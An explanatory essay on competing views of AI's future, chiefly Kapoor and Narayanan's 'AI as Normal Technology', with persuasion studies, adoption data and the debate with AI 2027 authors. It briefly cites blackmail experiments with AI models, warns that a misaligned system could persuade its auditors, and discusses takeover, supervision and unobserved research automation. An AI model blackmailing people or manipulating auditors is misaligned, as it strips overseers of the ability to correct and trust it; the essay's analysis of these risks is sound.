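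In chess, people seem to have remained useful partners to computers for a decade or more after a computer beat the world champion, but not indefinitely. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov introduced a form of the game in which both players use computers. In 2005 two American amateurs skilled with chess software won an online tournament that was also open to computer-assisted grandmasters. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see any major advantage of human–computer teams over computers alone. In a 2017 tournament a program came first and the best human–computer team third, though Kasparov still thought that year a good operator could beat the best machine.

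Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, but in medicine or politics people also decide what counts as a good result. An AI that calculates better doesn't gain the right to decide this for them. Deciding takes attention, though, and AI agents could make far more decisions than people can review. A trillion agents would be 125 for every person on Earth. If each agent made one decision a minute that deserved review, a person would face 60,000 in an eight-hour day. At ten seconds each, they could review 2,880, or about 5%.

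People no longer help chess computers play better, but they still play professionally because tournaments ban computer help and audiences want to watch people. A society could similarly reserve votes, judgeships or company boards for people, provided that those people could understand enough to use their authority.

### Likely, desirable and safe

Evans and colleagues call their vision "neither utopian nor dystopian", but evolutionary. People and AI are already becoming more closely connected and will probably continue to, but that doesn't mean the most capable intelligence will include people. The earlier leaps are few, historians choose them in hindsight, and the list leaves out new forms of cooperation that failed, so an analogy with them can suggest what is possible but not how likely it is. To rule out a single leader, Evans and colleagues would have to show that no company, state or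 AI could pull far enough ahead, and they don't examine takeoff speed or the size of the leaders' margins.

Integration wouldn't necessarily be good for people either. In several of the great transitions in evolution, the units that joined lost their independence. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but have lost most of their genes and can't live alone. Most cells in an animal's body leave no descendants in the next generation, and many destroy themselves when the body no longer needs them. The introduction to a collection of papers, *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, treats the relation between people and any larger organism they might form as an open and speculative question. Even the Sumerian scribe is an uncomfortable example, because he served a system he didn't understand, and early states used records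 like his to collect taxes and organise forced labour.

Supporters of the global brain have often been hopeful about it. The Global Brain Institute's *Francis Heylighen* page calls the idea a "much needed counterweight" to predictions of doom. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives a reason to think the AI members of such a network would be safe. Living things strive to survive because natural selection eliminated those that didn't, whereas a language model takes its goals from its users. Like Belrose and Pope, he thinks models absorb human values from human writing, so one asked to maximise paperclip production wouldn't suggest human flesh as a raw material. He adds that no AI could relentlessly optimise a single goal in the real world, because there are too many possible plans to examine.

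However, an AI doesn't have to examine every plan to outmanoeuvre people, as chess programs show. Anthropic's blackmail experiments also count against relying on inherited values. Heylighen's argument is a good reason to doubt the caricature of a machine that pursues only paperclips, but it doesn't show that a society of capable agents would be safe.

Evans and colleagues' best reply is that their argument doesn't require evolution to be benign or agents to be virtuous. People already live with corporations and states that no individual fully controls, and have learned to restrain them by setting one power against another, as the founders of the United States intended. Institutions that combine people and AI systems are already forming, so rules for them would be useful whether or not a single superintelligence appears. A policy aimed only at preventing one might leave governments unprepared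 for billions of interacting agents.

This is a convincing reason to start building such institutions, but not a reason to ignore the danger of a single dominant AI. Checks and balances work only while no party can overpower the others, and until now every party has also depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. Courts and regulators would have to acquire the necessary systems and skills before a company, state or AI gained a decisive advantage, and public institutions usually take years to acquire them.

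## AI as normal technology: slow spread under human control

Public institutions and most companies usually take years to acquire new tools. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this slowness will determine how fast AI changes the world. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, even though both transformed society. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species that might escape human control. They expect its large economic and social effects to take decades, with people and organisations in charge throughout.

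"AI as Normal Technology" presents slow spread under human control as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. The paper doesn't claim that progress will stop. It forecasts AI far more advanced than today's but makes no prediction about what comes later. It compares this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but couldn't have predicted computers.

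### Why AI would spread slowly

Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into four stages, with an example of each:

1. Invention produces new methods and capabilities, such as large language models.
2. Innovation turns them into products, such as code editors with built-in AI.
3. In early adoption, individuals try the products, for instance to make simple apps.
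4. In adaptation, people change how they live and work to suit the technology. His example is extreme personalisation.

Invention can be fast while the other stages are slow. The technology behind the web had mostly settled by the mid-1990s, but developers needed another decade or two to realise the potential of web apps. Factory owners likewise gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them.

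One cause of delay is the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably. Few people would keep using a food delivery app that worked only 80% of the time. If an AI agent needs ten steps to book a trip and gets each one right 97% of the time, it will complete only about 74% of bookings correctly (0.97^10). Developers often have to fix such errors separately for each application.

Institutions and safety requirements add further delays. The progress of self-driving cars depends partly on how much testing a society tolerates on public roads. Kapoor and Narayanan think no society should or will let AI run large medical experiments on people by itself, so AI couldn't fully replace medical researchers however capable it became. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) gives the example of radiology at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group that was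 using more than 250 AI models and still hiring radiologists.

Test scores can hide these obstacles. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, explains that the tasks easiest to turn into tests tend to be the least like professional work. A model can therefore pass the bar exam long before it can practice law.

### Power, intelligence and supervision

Kapoor and Narayanan think the debate should be about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, instead of intelligence. An AI that designs a promising drug still needs a laboratory to make it, patients to test it on and a regulator to approve it. Most limits on the AI's power therefore lie outside it, and making it more intelligent doesn't remove them.

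"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that superintelligence, as people usually picture it, is an incoherent idea. Human intelligence includes the use of tools, the paper argues, so AI is not in any useful sense more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". If that is right, a forecast of when AI will surpass people is a poor guide to policy. The paper makes the same point about AGI. If a company announced that it had built AGI, businesses wouldn't learn from the announcement how to use it, and governments wouldn't learn which safety rules they needed.

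This argument has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that people add something to the AI they use, but in a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Second, some definitions of superintelligence don't need a single scale of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues compare an AI's results with those of tens of thousands of experts, a coherent comparison even if it is hard to carry out.

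Kapoor and Narayanan expect that as AI takes over more tasks, a growing share of human work will consist of controlling it. People would specify what they want, monitor the systems and check the results. Engineers can also restrict a system's access and add ways to stop it, so control doesn't depend entirely on aligning the model or having someone approve every action.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment gives reason to doubt that companies would keep paying supervisors who rarely found a mistake. Safety law could require supervisors, as aviation law requires pilots. But a legal requirement would guarantee only that they were present, and they would also need enough skill and time to notice when something was wrong.

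### Resilience and non-proliferation

Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because criminals can use AI to attack companies without the reorganisation that businesses need to go through first. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point themselves in a May 2026 essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the economy but not their view of the risks. Thompson thought AI might justify extraordinary government action, including bans on selling dangerous models.

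Such bans are a form of non-proliferation, which tries to keep most people from getting dangerous capabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, a society's ability to withstand and adapt to harm. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but the core techniques of AI are widely known. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. To hold back capabilities for longer, governments would have to license models and restrict those that anyone can download. One discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat these controls.

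*AI 2040* relies on the opposite premise, that chips are a physical bottleneck that inspectors can monitor. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because counting chips can limit the training of new frontier models but can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore have a good case against containing existing capabilities, but a weaker one against an agreement to slow the frontier. If publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months, slowing the frontier would slow them too.

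"AI as Normal Technology" uses computer security as its main precedent for resilience. When self-spreading programs began to cause billions of dollars in damage, software makers improved their products, issued patches faster and paid people who reported flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to the internet. Automated tools have been better than unaided experts at finding flaws for years, and defenders have used them to repair their own systems. In biology, suppliers could screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments could track dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

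Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the transition to be smooth. Schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences, and resilience requires a legislature and many agencies to work together, which both writers concede the American government does badly. This is a serious problem for their proposal, because attackers may gain new capabilities faster than a school district can replace its software.

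### The persuasion test

Kapoor and Narayanan also made predictions that could prove them wrong. They wrote that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams or use simple automated tools. They predicted the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They reasoned that chance limits how well anyone can do such tasks, and that people are already close to the limit.

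*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table compares the changes in rating with those after a chat on a neutral topic.

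| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with AI in the same experiment, while the other rows combine all three experiments. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

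The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

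These results don't quite contradict the prediction as worded. The AI clearly beat trained humans, both debaters and canvassers, but a change of opinion isn't an act, and a gift to charity isn't necessarily against the giver's interest, even though it costs money. An earlier quiz experiment, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite, comes closer to showing people acting against their own interest. *When large language models are more persuasive than incentivized humans, and why*, by Schoenegger and colleagues, reports that when persuaders argued for wrong answers that cost participants part of their bonus, the AI misled more participants than the human persuaders did. Those humans were online workers, however, not trained professionals, so this experiment doesn't fully contradict the prediction either.

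The reasoning behind the prediction has held up less well than the prediction itself. An AI beat world-class debaters by several points, which couldn't have happened if people were already close to the limit of persuasion. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that neither study gave people a team or an automated tool during the conversation. But if the tool were an AI that drafted the messages, the study would no longer be comparing people with AI.

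The practical danger is also smaller than the immediate effects suggest. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who typed to a stranger for about 14 minutes, and campaigners can't easily get most voters to do that. But people may talk to the same AI assistant every day, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

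### Forecasting and a general assistant

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, reported that superforecasters (people with records of unusually accurate predictions) still beat the best language model on its ForecastBench test. The institute extended the trend and expected models to catch up around November 2026. The normal-technology prediction about forecasting held in 2025, but a year-old result can't show whether it still holds.

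Kapoor and Narayanan predicted only that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than people, so even a tie wouldn't refute their claim. To refute it, an AI would have to win clearly on geopolitical questions, ideally against a human team with simple tools. ForecastBench also includes questions about economic and other statistics, so its overall score isn't an exact test of the claim.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports another test Narayanan has proposed. He would revise his view if a general-purpose assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. In 2025 he and Kapoor noted that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel. Companies now sell agents that do far more. But whether these work "out of the box" depends on how many errors a user will accept, so the test is too vague to produce a clear result.

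### Adoption and output

The share of US firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures published by August 2026. At that rate, it would take almost ten more years to reach 80%. Adoption could speed up, since new technologies often spread faster once they become familiar, but the present pace fits the normal-technology view well.

The question is crude because it counts a firm that drafts a few emails with AI the same as one that has automated half its work. It may also miss employees who use AI without telling their managers.

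Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied software development after programmers adopted AI. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise correspondingly. At those rates, programmers do more than twice as much coding for each release as before. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. Some of the extra code may prove useful later, but the results so far are what Kapoor and Narayanan would expect.

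Capabilities have risen much faster than adoption, and Anthropic says that AI already writes most of its code.

### Inside an AI company

That contrast limits the argument from slow adoption. An AI company that automates its own research doesn't have to design a product, win customers or wait for other firms to reorganise. Its staff understand the technology and can start using a new model the day it is ready. A company could therefore build a superintelligence while most firms still used AI for little or nothing.

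Kapoor and Narayanan expect research automation to run into other bottlenecks. Computing power is limited, some skills may require data from the physical world, and researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas. The software study is also a reason for caution, since more code doesn't necessarily mean proportionately more progress. At Anthropic, too, the amount of code has grown far more than the pace of progress as estimated by METR, though the two figures use different starting periods.

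In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor acknowledged that they could be wrong and that self-improvement might speed up progress in AI methods without limit. They thought this could cause some sudden effects even if AI spread slowly through the economy, so they wanted systems that would give early warning of such acceleration.

They can still reply that an AI confined to one company has little power over the world. But their point about criminals also applies to a misaligned AI, which wouldn't need the economy to adopt it before it attacked a computer network. It might also gain power by influencing the people around it, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could use persuasion to influence its auditors. Slow adoption would make an immediate takeover harder by limiting how many factories and weapons such an AI could control at first, but it wouldn't prevent the AI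 from existing.

### The exchange with the AI Futures Project

Scott Alexander's main point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, his reply for the AI Futures Project, is self-improvement. The group expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, and expects the resulting models to make present estimates of what AI can't do irrelevant. Slow adoption by firms today is compatible with both forecasts, so data on it can't settle the disagreement. Measurements of research speed are more relevant, and METR's findings at Anthropic favour the AI Futures Project's forecast, though they have a wide margin of error and come from a single company.

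In a September 2025 guide to their thesis, published on their website AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan call their worldview "almost tautological" and add that people with the opposite view may feel the same about theirs. They found it strange that readers who were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 had started to agree with them, because the thesis doesn't depend on any one model. By the same reasoning, the much stronger models of 2026 don't refute it. But a view that no new model can overturn is hard to test, which makes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion more valuable.

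Both sides have also questioned their opponents' motives. Kapoor and Narayanan give less weight to company insiders because they profit from talk of rapid progress. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to wishful thinking. Both suspicions may be justified, but neither helps predict how fast AI research will advance.

In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published a joint statement with Kokotajlo and other contributors to *AI 2027*, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both groups agree that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, that it may keep failing at some everyday tasks until the end of the decade, and that alignment remains unsolved. They also agree that AI shouldn't control critical systems by itself, and that governments need the expertise to follow what companies are doing.

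In their 2026 writing, Kapoor and Narayanan keep the thesis but acknowledge how much agents have improved. In May, Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the records of the run, so nobody could check whether the agents had copied existing work. They still counted the experiment as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. They want independent researchers to run more tests of this kind, since ordinary benchmarks can't cover such long projects.

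In the same month they complained that the US government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both groups support, such as transparency and auditing. The White House accord that followed in September covers auditing but is voluntary. Both groups also want to prevent an AI company from automating its research unobserved. METR's investigation at Anthropic came close to the early warning they have in mind, but Anthropic could decide which evidence the public saw.
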